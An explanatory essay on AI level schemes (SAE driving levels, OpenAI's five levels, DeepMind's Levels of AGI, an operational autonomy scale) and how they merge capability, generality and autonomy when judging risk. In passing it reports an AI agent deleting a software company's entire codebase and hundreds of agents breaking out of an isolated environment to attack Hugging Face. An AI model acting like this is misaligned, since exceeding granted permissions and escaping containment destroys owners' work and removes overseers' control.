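# Capability, generality and autonomy in AI level schemes: where they are merged, where they are kept apart, and what this does to judgements of risk

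## What capability, generality and autonomy are, and how they can come apart

A level scheme for artificial intelligence (AI) is a list of named stages, ordered from lowest to highest. Companies, universities and standards bodies publish these schemes to describe how far the technology has come, to compare systems, and to decide what safeguards a system needs. Three properties recur in them. Capability is how well a system performs a task when it tries. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard of performance. Autonomy is how far it acts without human involvement. Some schemes keep a separate scale for each property, while others combine two or all three into a single scale.

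The difference is easiest to see near the top of level schemes, where many place artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, leaves autonomy out of the definition and says that developers may build an AGI and choose not to deploy it autonomously. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which scores competing definitions of AGI, also interprets the DeepMind paper as treating autonomy as a description of how people and the system interact, and as allowing a system to reach any level of AGI without it.

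### Capability and generality

Morris and colleagues call capability "performance", or depth, and grade it by comparison with people. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, an "Expert" system as well as the 90th, a "Virtuoso" system as well as the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Stockfish, a chess engine, and AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, are both Superhuman on this scale, but each does only one thing. A chess engine also does nothing on its own. Someone enters a position, and the engine returns a move and stops.

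Capability in this sense means potential. Morris and colleagues require only a demonstration that a system can do a task, whether or not anyone has put it to use, and they accept that it may perform worse in practice. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert, but thought it might only be Competent in practice because most people found it too hard to write the instructions needed to get its best images.

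Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance, so it depends on the target chosen. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chat models wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but that on most tasks, including mathematics, they were only "Emerging", meaning equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. Those models were therefore general by the Emerging standard but narrow by the Competent one. Chat models have improved a great deal since then, but their generality still depends on the standard used. The choice of standard also mattered in a dispute at the time over whether such models already were AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that they were, since generality is the property that matters. Morris and colleagues replied that a model which can write code, but not reliably,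 is not yet general in a useful sense.

Their own scale has only two grades of breadth, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) proposed five in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel found it too coarse to treat generality as a yes-or-no property. A system at their top level can do the whole range of human cognitive tasks in every domain. The finer scale is probably better for comparing real products, since most are broader than a chess engine but narrower than a system at that top level.

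A chat model that only answers questions is general but not autonomous. It can answer questions on subjects as different as tax law and poetry, but it does nothing until it receives the next message.

### Autonomy and its three senses

A system can be autonomous with little capability or generality. A short script that runs every night and deletes any file more than thirty days old may go unchecked for years, but it does only this one chore, and any clerk would make better decisions about which files to keep. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than a hundred contributors, gives the similar example of a robotic lawn mower, which has high autonomy but lacks generality and intelligence. The agenda takes its diagram of the three properties from Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), with autonomy as independence of action,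 generality as breadth of scope, and intelligence (called capability here) as competence at a task. It also describes a self-driving car that outperforms every human driver. Such a car would be both capable and autonomous, but the agenda treats the risk of losing control of it as negligible because it can only drive.

Not everyone would call the script autonomous. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) puts the PID controller, a feedback loop that can hold a furnace at a set temperature, on the lowest of its four autonomy levels, "little or no autonomy". Image classifiers are one level higher. Yet such a controller can run for months without an operator, while a classifier does nothing until someone gives it a picture. The scale seems to rank systems by sophistication, and the paper places AGI at the top because it holds that this much autonomy requires high intelligence. David Kaber,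 as summarised in *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (2026), sets three conditions for autonomy: viability, independence and self-governance. He does not treat it as a higher level of automation. The script has independence but hardly any self-governance. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a review of definitions, cites another account in which intelligence is itself one of the dimensions of autonomy, along with operational independence and collaboration with other systems.

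These are legitimate uses of the word, but if intelligence is part of the definition of autonomy, an unintelligent system can't count as autonomous, whatever the evidence. With the narrower meaning, how far a system acts without human involvement, we can use evidence to find out whether autonomy and intelligence go together.

Even the narrower meaning covers three different things. Suppose a firm buys software that can process an invoice from receipt to payment without help. That is its unaided ability, which is a kind of capability. The firm requires an employee to approve each payment, and this sets the software's permitted autonomy, which is how far the developer or user allows it to act without approval. Then someone misconfigures an account, and for a week payments go out without approval. During that week the software's ability is unchanged, but its actual autonomy, which is how far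 it in fact acts without approval, is higher than the firm has permitted.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue for people who draft AI safety standards, notes that some existing definitions treat autonomy as the absence of human oversight and others as the ability to act in a complex environment and adapt to it. It combines the two, defining autonomy as the ability to perform long sequences of actions in complex environments without needing human supervision or correction. It then sets out two separate scales. The first, taken from the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, grades supervision in six levels. At the low end, a human operator fully controls the system; in the middle, the system works by itself while someone stands ready to take over; at the high end, it carries out its entire mission alone.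 The second scale also has six levels but grades ability, without considering supervision. Its criteria are whether a system's workings are open to view, whether the same input always produces the same output, whether the system learns during operation, whether it can adjust its connections to its environment with the help of others, and whether it can modify or copy itself.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a matter of permission. It defines autonomy as "the extent to which an AI agent is designed to operate without user ...", where an AI agent is software that takes actions in some environment, such as clicking a button or fetching a web page. The word "designed" matters because Feng and colleagues hold that the developer decides how autonomous an agent is. Without changing the agent's model, tools or surroundings, the developer can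 choose among five levels, from the user as operator to the user as observer. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weaker one can work alone on a simple, well-defined job.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), writing from inside ExxonMobil, make the same distinction in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They give an agent one rating for what it can do and another for what the organisation authorises it to do. They point out that firms already treat staff this way, since an employee may be fully able to do a job alone and still need a manager's approval first. In their framework, an agent's ability sets the maximum permission it can be given, and the risk of the particular use determines how far below that maximum its permission is set. They object that driving-automation levels merge ability and permission into a single scale.

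In *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, Pittman (2024) notes that a system may turn out to be more or less autonomous in operation than its designers specified during development, and he regards neither as desirable. The *Singapore Consensus* includes a July 2025 example of a system acting more autonomously than intended, in which an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase, an irreversible action that went beyond anything its users had anticipated.

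It may be more common for a model to exercise less autonomy than it is capable of. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (Anthropic, 2026) studied how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, works for real users, and found that only about one in a thousand stretches of uninterrupted work lasted longer than 42 minutes. The evaluation organisation METR had estimated that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic concluded that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise, but cautions that the two figures measure different things. METR's is the time a person would need, under idealised conditions and with no human interaction, while Anthropic's is the time the software ran before it stopped to ask or a user interrupted. The size of the gap therefore can't be calculated from these figures, and a statement such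 as "this model has five hours of autonomy" is ambiguous because it could refer to either measure.

The senses of autonomy are hard to keep apart, even for people who set out to do so. Feng and colleagues' definition concerns permitted autonomy, but the test they propose largely measures unaided ability. In the test, an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches the required success rate on all of them, it receives the highest autonomy level. If not, testers add human help step by step until it succeeds. An agent that was built to run entirely alone but often fails would belong at the top by the definition, since its design involves no user. The test would place it lower because it needs help to succeed.

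### Agency

Feng and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy, though writers often use the two words interchangeably. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They use "intention" to mean only an impetus for action, so the word can apply to software without any claim about minds. An AI agent's degree of agency depends partly on its tools, because it cannot carry out an action without the means to do so.

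Their example compares two agents. The first has only one tool, a calculator. It cannot browse the web or write to a file, so its agency is low, but its autonomy is high if it runs continuously in the background of an application, working through large volumes of calculations without user supervision. The second has many tools but stops to ask for its user's feedback before going further, so it has more agency and less autonomy than the first.

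The distinction is useful in practice because the two properties respond to different measures. Taking away a tool reduces agency, and requiring approval reduces permitted autonomy. A developer worried about the calculator agent would gain little by restricting its tools further, and would gain more by having someone check its results. The risk from the well-equipped agent depends heavily on whether it actually stops to ask for approval.

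### What an ordered scale takes for granted

One of the two assumptions behind a ladder of levels is that any two systems can be ranked, either as equal or with one above the other. This holds when the ladder measures a single property, but often fails when it combines capability, generality and autonomy, as the systems described so far show.

| System | Capability | Generality | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
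| Chess engine | Superhuman at its task | One game | Moves only on request |
| Chat model that only answers | Varies from task to task | Very wide | Idle between questions |
| File-deleting script | Very low | One chore | Runs for years alone |

One system clearly outranks another if it is at least as high on all three properties and higher on at least one. No pair in the table meets that condition. The engine plays better chess than the chat model but can do far fewer other things, and the script beats both only on autonomy. Mathematicians call this arrangement a partial order because some pairs have no ranking, whereas a ladder needs a total order, in which every pair is ranked.

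A designer can impose a total order by setting a minimum for every property at every level. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) does this with separate scores for abilities such as reasoning, memory and tool use. Each score is the system's worst result across the tests of that ability, and a system reaches a level if it meets that level's threshold for every ability. The drawback is that the weakest score decides the level, so a superhuman chess engine is placed near the bottom, and two systems at the same level can have little in common. For example, if every threshold is 0.5, a system that scores 0.9 for capability and 0.5 for autonomy is at the same level as one that scores 0.5 for capability and 0.9 for autonomy.

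The other assumption is that whatever rises between one pair of levels does not fall between the next. Otherwise "higher" means different things at different points on the scale. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) breaks this rule at its first step. The bottom level, fixed automation, requires an autonomy score of at least 0.95, while the level above it, for agents built on language models, requires only 0.5. The requirement drops because the higher score applies to scripted workflows and the lower one to less predictable tasks. But a reader who took the level number as a measure of autonomy would put these two levels in the wrong order.

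The ability scale in Gipiškis and colleagues has a similar flaw. Systems on its first level are transparent, those on the second are not, and those from the third upwards are transparent again. The scale's five yes-or-no traits allow 32 combinations, but it names only six, and none of these fits a system that is both opaque and unpredictable, as many large language models are. The catalogue nonetheless states that more autonomous systems pose a "superset" of the risks of less autonomous ones, meaning all the same risks and more. That would follow if every risky trait found on one level were also present on all higher levels, but opacity appears only on the second.

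According to Pittman's review, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues would abandon levels of autonomy altogether because they consider discrete levels meaningless at best and dangerous at worst, while Panos Antsaklis considers them vital for comparing systems. The examples of the chess engine and the script don't settle this disagreement, because hardly anyone denies that capability, generality and autonomy can vary separately. A single scale for all three would still be accurate enough for many purposes, and do little harm, if the AI systems that people actually build and deploy gained them more or less together.

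There are grounds for thinking that the three properties might move together. Morris and colleagues expect autonomy to correlate with the other two, since more capable systems "unlock" ways of working that leave more to the machine, though they add that designers and users choose which of these to adopt. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that leading systems have become more autonomous, more general and more intelligent. This shared trend is limited evidence, because properties that all rise over the years can still be at different levels in a given system. People who use a ladder to judge risk usually assess one system, in one setting and with one set of permissions. Those who accept a single sequence of levels and those who want a separate autonomy scale, or no levels at all, disagree about whether the three properties move together closely enough for one ladder to work in that case too.

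## Ladders that merge the three, and the case for a single sequence

Published ladders merge capability, generality and autonomy in three ways. A ladder may switch properties between levels, so that one step up means more autonomy and another means more generality. A single level may require a system to meet minimums for several properties at once. A ladder may also define one property through another, for instance by counting a better memory as greater autonomy. The best-known ladder of automation, the one for cars, ranks autonomy until its last step, which is about generality. OpenAI's five levels of 2024 switch properties at almost every step. A scale from 2025 sets joint minimums and also includes other abilities in what it calls autonomy.

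### The driving levels

Engineers and lawmakers describe automated driving with six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines these levels, classifies each driving feature by whether a person or the system does each part of the driving. The parts are controlling steering and speed, watching the road and responding to what happens there, and the fallback, which is the response needed when the feature fails or reaches its limits. The classification also depends on the range of conditions, such as road type, speed and weather, for which the manufacturer designed the feature.

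| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | No limit applies |
| 1 Driver assistance | Driver and car | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 Partial | Car | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 Conditional | Car | Car | Person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 High | Car | Car | Car | Limited |
| 5 Full | Car | Car | Car | Unlimited |

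At Level 1 the car either steers or controls its speed, as with cruise control that keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead. At Level 2 it does both, but the driver still watches the road and steps in when necessary. A Level 3 feature does all the driving while it is switched on, provided that a person is ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the car also handles the fallback, for example by pulling onto the shoulder and turning on its hazard lights, so the passenger can be asleep. Each step takes a job away from the driver and increases the car's autonomy.

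A Level 4 car already does all the jobs it could take over from a human driver, so the step to Level 5 is an increase in generality. The two levels differ only in the last column of the table. A Level 4 car can drive only in some places or some weather, while a Level 5 car can drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled person reasonably could.

SAE International describes the division of work and the range of conditions as "orthogonal", meaning that either can vary without the other, but says that it collapses them into one set of levels "for simplicity". To describe a feature accurately at any level from 1 to 4, people should give both the level and the conditions, a pair that the standard calls a usage specification, because "Level 4" alone could mean a car that parks itself or one that drives the length of a motorway.

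The number can mislead when it is given without the conditions. Shuttles on enclosed courses at airports have operated at Level 4 for decades, because nothing unexpected can get onto their route. A Level 3 feature that copes with mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads needs far better technology, yet it has the lower number. SAE International answers that its levels are "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers are names and don't imply that Level 4 is better than Level 3, more sophisticated, or due to arrive later. Most people will probably still read a list numbered from 0 to 5 as a ranking.

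It is also hard to say which sense of autonomy the levels express. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do, and according to the standard, no set of tests could conclusively verify that level. A prototype designed for Level 4 stays at Level 4 even while a test driver supervises every trip, so the level doesn't show what the car is currently allowed to do. It doesn't show actual autonomy either. If the person behind the wheel of a Level 3 car falls asleep, the car has no human backup, but its level doesn't change and that person still officially counts as ready to take over.

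At Level 5, ability takes precedence over permission. A car that can drive on every road in the United States still counts as Level 5 if legal or business reasons keep it out of Canada and Mexico, because the limit isn't technological. Zheng and colleagues are therefore partly right that the driving levels merge ability with permission, but the levels mostly record the manufacturer's intended role for the finished product rather than either one.

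SAE International avoids the word "autonomous". Robotics and AI researchers had long used it for systems with both the ability and the authority to make decisions independently, but in popular use it came to cover almost any automation. Some people apply it only to Level 5, others to every level, and some US state laws from about Level 3 up. The standard also assigns levels to features, so one car might offer Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 assistance on highways, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. AI products raise the same difficulty, since one model can power both a chat window and an agent, and a single level for the model would be wrong for at least one of them.

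### OpenAI's five levels

In July 2024 OpenAI showed its employees a five-level ladder for tracking its progress towards AI that outperforms people. Executives and other senior leaders had drawn it up and considered it a work in progress, according to the Bloomberg report that TechCentral republished. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* lists the one-line definitions of the levels from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg reproduced.

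| Level | Definition in OpenAI's document | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Chatbots | "AI with conversational language" | Starting point |
| 2 Reasoners | "human-level problem-solving" | Capability |
| 3 Agents | "systems that can take actions" | Agency, and perhaps autonomy |
| 4 Innovators | "AI that can aid in invention" | Capability |
| 5 Organizations | "AI that can do the work of an organization" | All three properties |

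OpenAI's spokesman gave Bloomberg fuller descriptions of some levels, and they don't always match the document. He described Level 2 as solving basic problems as well as a person who has a doctorate but no access to tools. This is a standard of capability that leaves agency aside by ruling out tools. He described Level 3 as covering systems that can spend several days taking actions on a user's behalf. The document's wording requires much less autonomy, since software that presses one button after its user approves the click can "take actions". Neither version of Level 3 sets a standard for how well the system must perform those actions.

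Level 4 returns to capability, but the two versions differ on whether a person stays involved. The document describes AI that can "aid in invention", while TechCentral describes AI that can come up with innovations. A system that suggests compounds to a chemist, who chooses among them and runs the experiments, fits the first wording. It would also be less autonomous than a Level 3 agent that works through a week of errands, so autonomy may fall between Levels 3 and 4. At Level 5, capability, generality and autonomy all rise. Doing the work of an organisation requires generality, because the work includes accounts, sales and hiring. It also requires capability at each of these tasks and enough autonomy that people no longer have to do them, although the definition leaves open whether people would still be in charge.

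Axios remarked that neither OpenAI's five levels nor DeepMind's mention AI that might become autonomous, by which it meant able to act on its own initiative without human direction. This is true of OpenAI's wording, since an agent acting on a user's behalf was given its job by that user. But Level 3 does include working without human involvement, at least in the version where agents work for several days. An agent can work for a long time without involving anyone and still be pursuing a goal that somebody set.

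The ladder also omits AGI, the goal it was supposed to measure progress towards, as Goldman (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*. She asked whether OpenAI would claim AGI at Level 5, at Level 4 if an AI helped to cure cancer, or at a future Level 6, and where superintelligence would fit. The answer had commercial consequences because, under OpenAI's structure at the time, its board decided when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences covered only technology from before that point.

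The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter sets a minimum for autonomy ("highly autonomous"), capability ("outperform humans") and generality ("most economically valuable work"). A system that falls short on any of the three is not AGI, however well it does on the others.

It is less clear what the charter means by autonomy. Suppose a system could do most paid work better than people, but its owner required an employee to sign off every result. The system is AGI if "autonomous" refers to what it could do alone, but not if the word refers to what it is allowed to do alone. In the second case, the owner could turn it into AGI just by dropping the requirement. In his February 2023 essay "Planning for AGI and Beyond", which the newsletter enlightenedspectator contrasts with the charter, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman defined AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". This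 definition avoids the problem because a system under constant supervision can qualify.

The ambiguity affects claims that AGI has arrived. When OpenAI released its model Astra in 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". As quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*, he argued that the models were solving century-old mathematical problems and could speed up the economy and help people in their personal lives. These are reasons to think the models are capable and fairly general, but they don't bear on whether the models are "highly autonomous", which the charter also requires. Altman had said a few days earlier that AGI was "at best" a very poorly defined term.

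It is unclear whether OpenAI still uses the five levels. Its most recent proposal for marking progress uses a different measure. "People must remain in control of the future", an essay Altman and Brockman published on 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and for proof of adequate safeguards before developers pass each of a series of capability thresholds. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company thinks the most promising basis for the thresholds is perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as unsure about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

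Thresholds of this kind would also form a ladder, but it would rank only capability. A model has the same perplexity on a given text whether it answers questions in a chat window or runs an agent with access to a company's bank account. The new proposal treats oversight separately, whereas the five levels of 2024 leave it out. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that, for the first threshold, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

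### A scale that measures first and merges afterwards

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* is modelled on the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by the energy they can extract. The paper criticises popular ladders for being descriptive, with no way to test which level a system has reached, and replaces them with ten measured scores between 0 and 1. These include autonomy and generality, as well as planning, memory, tool use, self-revision and economic output.

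To measure autonomy, testers count how many actions a system takes on each task before anyone interrupts it. They divide the count by a fixed cap, treat anything above the cap as 1, and average the results over all tasks. For generality, they sort the tasks into families and work out the share of families in which the system's average quality reaches a set threshold. Both results then pass through a calibration step that compares them with a baseline and a target. Apart from that step, the formulas are:

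autonomy = average over tasks of min(uninterrupted actions ÷ cap, 1)

generality = families that reach their quality threshold ÷ all families

These formulas keep the two properties clearly separate. The autonomy score counts actions whether or not they succeed, so even a poor system can score high. The paper merges the two properties afterwards, when it turns the scores into levels.

The lowest level, AAI-0, is fixed automation, such as a script that copies figures from one form to another. AAI-1, for agents built on language models, adds some planning and the use of at least three tools, which is mainly a gain in agency and capability. From AAI-2 upwards, nearly every requirement rises at each step. AAI-2 also requires a system to keep improving itself for at least seven days in at least one domain, and to retain 80 per cent of its starting performance without human repairs while its software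 environment changes over seven days. At AAI-3, which the paper calls "Baby AGI", a system must improve itself in several domains and find and install a new type of tool that measurably helps it. AAI-4, "Full AGI", requires generality on a par with that of human professionals.

Two invented systems show what the joint minimums do. Assume ten task families, a cap of 50 actions and a calibration that leaves the scores unchanged. A stock-control agent takes at least 50 actions without interruption on every task, so its autonomy is 1.0. It reaches the quality threshold in only one family, so its generality is 0.1. Its poor work in the other nine families doesn't lower its autonomy score, because the formula counts only actions. An office assistant reaches the threshold in nine families, so its generality is 0.9, but it stops for approval after every five actions, so its autonomy is 5 ÷ 50, or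 0.1.

| | Autonomy | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for AAI-2 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Minimum for AAI-3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Minimum for AAI-4 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Stock-control agent | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Office assistant | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Each system meets one of the minimums for AGI and fails the other minimum even for AAI-2. The stock-control agent could still reach AAI-1, which has no minimum for generality. The assistant can't, because AAI-1 requires an autonomy of 0.5. If it stops just as often on scripted work, it also misses AAI-0, which requires 0.95, and so has no place on the scale even though it does nine kinds of work well. If its owner removes the approval step, its autonomy could rise to 1.0, and it would meet the AAI-4 minimums for generality and autonomy. Its final level would depend on the other eight scores and on the self-improvement tests, but a change in permission alone could move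 it far up the ladder while its capability stayed the same.

The paper also combines the ten scores into one index, a weighted geometric mean. This multiplies the scores, each raised to the power of its weight, and then takes the root that corresponds to the total weight. The method is meant to penalise lopsided systems, and a zero on any score makes the whole index zero. But by default, autonomy and generality together carry only a fifth of the total weight. If both systems scored 0.8 on everything else, each would have an index of about 0.66, compared with 0.8 for a system that scored 0.8 throughout. The penalty is modest, and because both systems get the same index, it doesn't show which property is missing. The full table of scores does, and the paper requires every assessment to include it.

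The scale's name, the Autonomous AI Scale, is also confusing. *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, a later paper by the same author, calls it a "hierarchy of autonomy", but autonomy is only one of the ten scores. A system held back by poor memory could rise a level when its memory improved, and so count as more autonomous without acting more independently. The two papers also describe the bottom level differently. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* describes AAI-0 systems as non-autonomous and needing human oversight at every step, whereas the earlier paper gives AAI-0 the highest minimum autonomy score of any level up to AAI-4, though only on scripted work. Both descriptions make sense, because a script runs without help but can't decide anything for itself.

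### The case for one sequence

Some sources explicitly defend a single list. SAE International says that its levels clarify the driver's role, help to settle which vehicles a law covers, give engineers a framework for specifications, and provide a shorthand that saves considerable time and effort. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* argues that a composite of many scores discourages developers from tuning a system to do well on one set of tests. In July 2024, TechRadar's *OpenAI has a new scale* said that levels made sense for any developer, and that OpenAI's might become a universal standard for evaluating other companies' models. OpenAI said its levels were meant to help people understand its thinking about safety and the future of AI.

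None of this explains why agents should rank above reasoners, or innovators above agents. The 2024 reports give OpenAI's purpose but not its reasons for the order, so anyone defending the order has to reconstruct them.

The best argument for a single sequence is probably that working unaided is itself an ability. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. If errors are independent, a system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish the job in about 37 per cent of attempts, and one that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time will finish in about 90 per cent. A person who reads and corrects each answer in a conversation would hardly notice the improvement, but it determines whether anyone can leave the system alone for a day. A system that works alone also has to plan, keep track of what it has done and notice when something has gone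 wrong. On this view, Level 3 is a harder test of capability than Level 2, and the ladder measures the same thing at every level.

The argument works for unaided ability, but only when the tasks are similarly difficult. The airport shuttle runs all day without a driver because its route is easy, and the file-deleting script's task is even easier. If OpenAI's Level 3 had a stated standard of difficulty, such as several days of work that would normally need a trained accountant, reaching it would demonstrate capability, but it still wouldn't show what the system is permitted to do.

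A ladder could also be useful if it measures different things at different stages, as long as the stages usually come in the same order. Paediatricians use lists of milestones that mix movement, speech and social behaviour. Most children reach these milestones in roughly the same order, so a doctor can use the list to judge what to expect next and when to worry. If AI systems generally learned to converse, then to reason, then to act for long periods, OpenAI's list would be helpful in the same way. But doctors' confidence in milestones comes from observations of very many children. OpenAI's order was a forecast when it drew up the list, since by its own account it had reached only the first level and was close to the second.

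Human abilities don't reliably follow that order. A courier or housekeeper can act on someone's behalf for days without being able to solve doctorate-level problems. Many grocery, taxi and manufacturing firms employ nobody with a doctorate, and most of them have never invented anything, so doing the work of an organisation seems to require neither Level 2 nor Level 4. An AI system might likewise produce original ideas before it can work alone for an afternoon, or run a routine business without producing any. If AI can reach the levels in almost any order, they are closer to a list of uses for AI than to stages of progress.

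A defender can reply that language models differ from people in ways that tie some of the levels together. They already recall more facts than any person with a doctorate and work much faster. Once one can work alone for days, a company can run a thousand copies and give each a role, so Level 5 might follow soon after Level 3. Reasoning about an unfamiliar problem may also depend on skills an agent needs, such as choosing a next step and checking the result, which would link Levels 2 and 3. But the more closely the levels depend on one another, the fewer separate stages the ladder has. Comparison with human standards also becomes less useful, because a system that matched a person with a doctorate on each problem while working hundreds of times faster would already exceed human level in one important respect at Level 2.

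Events in 2026 show how hard it is to place real systems on the list. Brockman said OpenAI's models had solved old problems in mathematics, which resembles Level 4. According to Formosa Deportiva, hundreds of agents running on other, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their isolated environment that summer and worked together to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Coordination among hundreds of agents is part of what Level 5 would involve, but the attack did not amount to doing the work of an organisation. Its most striking feature was that the agents acted far beyond their permission, which none of the five levels covers.

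*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* offers a proof that any AAI-3 system which meets certain conditions will reach AAI-4, and then AAI-5 (superintelligence), after using a finite amount of resources. This is a stronger claim than that the levels usually come in order. The system's rate of self-improvement must keep rising towards its maximum, it must keep spending resources at or above some minimum rate, and it must continue to pass the tests of maintenance and expansion. The condition that matters most for a single sequence is that any of the ten scores below the next level's minimum must increase by at least a fixed amount for each unit of resources spent.

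Given that condition, the result for each score is simple arithmetic. If a system's autonomy score starts at 0.75 and gains at least 0.01 per unit, it will reach the AAI-4 minimum of 0.90 within 15 units. The same holds for generality, planning and the other scores, and the slowest one determines how long the process takes. But the proof assumes that no property stays behind while the others rise, which critics of a single ladder dispute. If an owner requires approval after every five actions, that holds the autonomy score down no matter how much the system puts into improving itself, and the condition fails. The theorem makes clear what a single sequence depends on, but only measurements of how the properties change from one system to the next can show whether real systems meet the condition.

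Another reason to want a single ladder is that companies and regulators need a yes or no when deciding whether to add a safeguard, and a ladder gives one because a system has either reached the relevant level or not. Anthropic's safety levels, for example, tie stricter protections to higher levels. But a rule can also give a yes or no without merging capability, generality and autonomy. A firm could require extra monitoring for any agent that both performs at an expert standard and may spend money without approval, and it could check each condition separately.

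The remaining advantage of a single sequence is ease of communication. Six levels are easier to remember than ten scores, and a driver who knows that a feature is Level 2 rather than Level 3 knows that someone still has to watch the road. This works because the step between those two levels changes only whether the driver has to watch the road. Knowing that a system is at OpenAI's Level 4 (innovators) rather than Level 3 (agents) doesn't help a user decide how closely to supervise it, since an innovator might need more supervision than an agent, or less.

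## Schemes that give autonomy its own scale

Engineers graded autonomy on its own long before anyone ranked AI systems by how well they match people. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation for the remote control of undersea vehicles. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a firm's own agents by risk, traces the current AI scales back to that one through the levels of driving automation. The current scales differ in what they grade. As *Defining AI Agents* points out, DeepMind's scheme grades the AI's role, while Feng and colleagues grade the user's. Zheng and colleagues grade what an organisation permits. All of them rate autonomy separately from capability, but their definitions of the autonomy levels still include some capability.

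### DeepMind's matrix and autonomy table

DeepMind's scheme has a matrix for capability and generality and a separate table for autonomy. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of a 2023 paper, puts performance in the rows of the matrix and generality in the columns. A September 2025 revision renames the Virtuoso level "Exceptional" but keeps the example ratings from September 2023, so the ratings for general systems are probably out of date.

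| Performance | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1 Emerging | Unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2 Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3 Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
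| 4 Exceptional | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5 Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

A general system's row is the minimum level it reaches on most tasks, so a Competent AGI could still be Superhuman at a few. Morris and colleagues don't fix what share of tasks counts as "most", though they expect it to be very high. The matrix does not include autonomy, so Stockfish stays in the same cell whether a student types in each position or a program enters it in online tournaments all night.

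The autonomy table describes what the AI does and what is left for the person. It also lists the capability that "unlocks" each level.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | Possible with | Likely with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 No AI | Person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | No AI | No AI |
| 1 Tool | Person controls the task, AI automates small parts | Translating a sign with an app | Emerging narrow | Competent narrow |
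| 2 Consultant | AI has a substantial role, but only when asked | Summarising documents | Competent narrow | Expert narrow, Emerging AGI |
| 3 Collaborator | Equal partners who coordinate goals and tasks | Training at chess with an AI | Emerging AGI | Expert narrow, Competent AGI |
| 4 Expert | AI leads, person guides it or does sub-tasks | Scientific discovery, such as protein folding | Exceptional narrow | Expert AGI |
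| 5 Agent | AI is fully autonomous | Personal assistants (not yet unlocked) | No entry | Exceptional AGI, superintelligence |

Capability unlocks a level of autonomy when people could successfully deploy a system in that role and would adopt it. Narrow systems usually need to perform better than general ones to unlock the same level. For example, an Expert narrow system or an Emerging AGI is likely to unlock the Consultant level, because a general system that is weak overall may be much stronger on some tasks.

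Morris and colleagues write that autonomy levels are "unlocked, but not determined, by" rising capability. In their account, capability sets the highest level available, but designers and users can choose any lower level and may prefer one well below the limit. Even when fully self-driving cars are common, people learning to drive or taking a driving test will still need to drive, some enthusiasts will drive for pleasure, and anyone may have to drive when bad weather stops the sensors from working.

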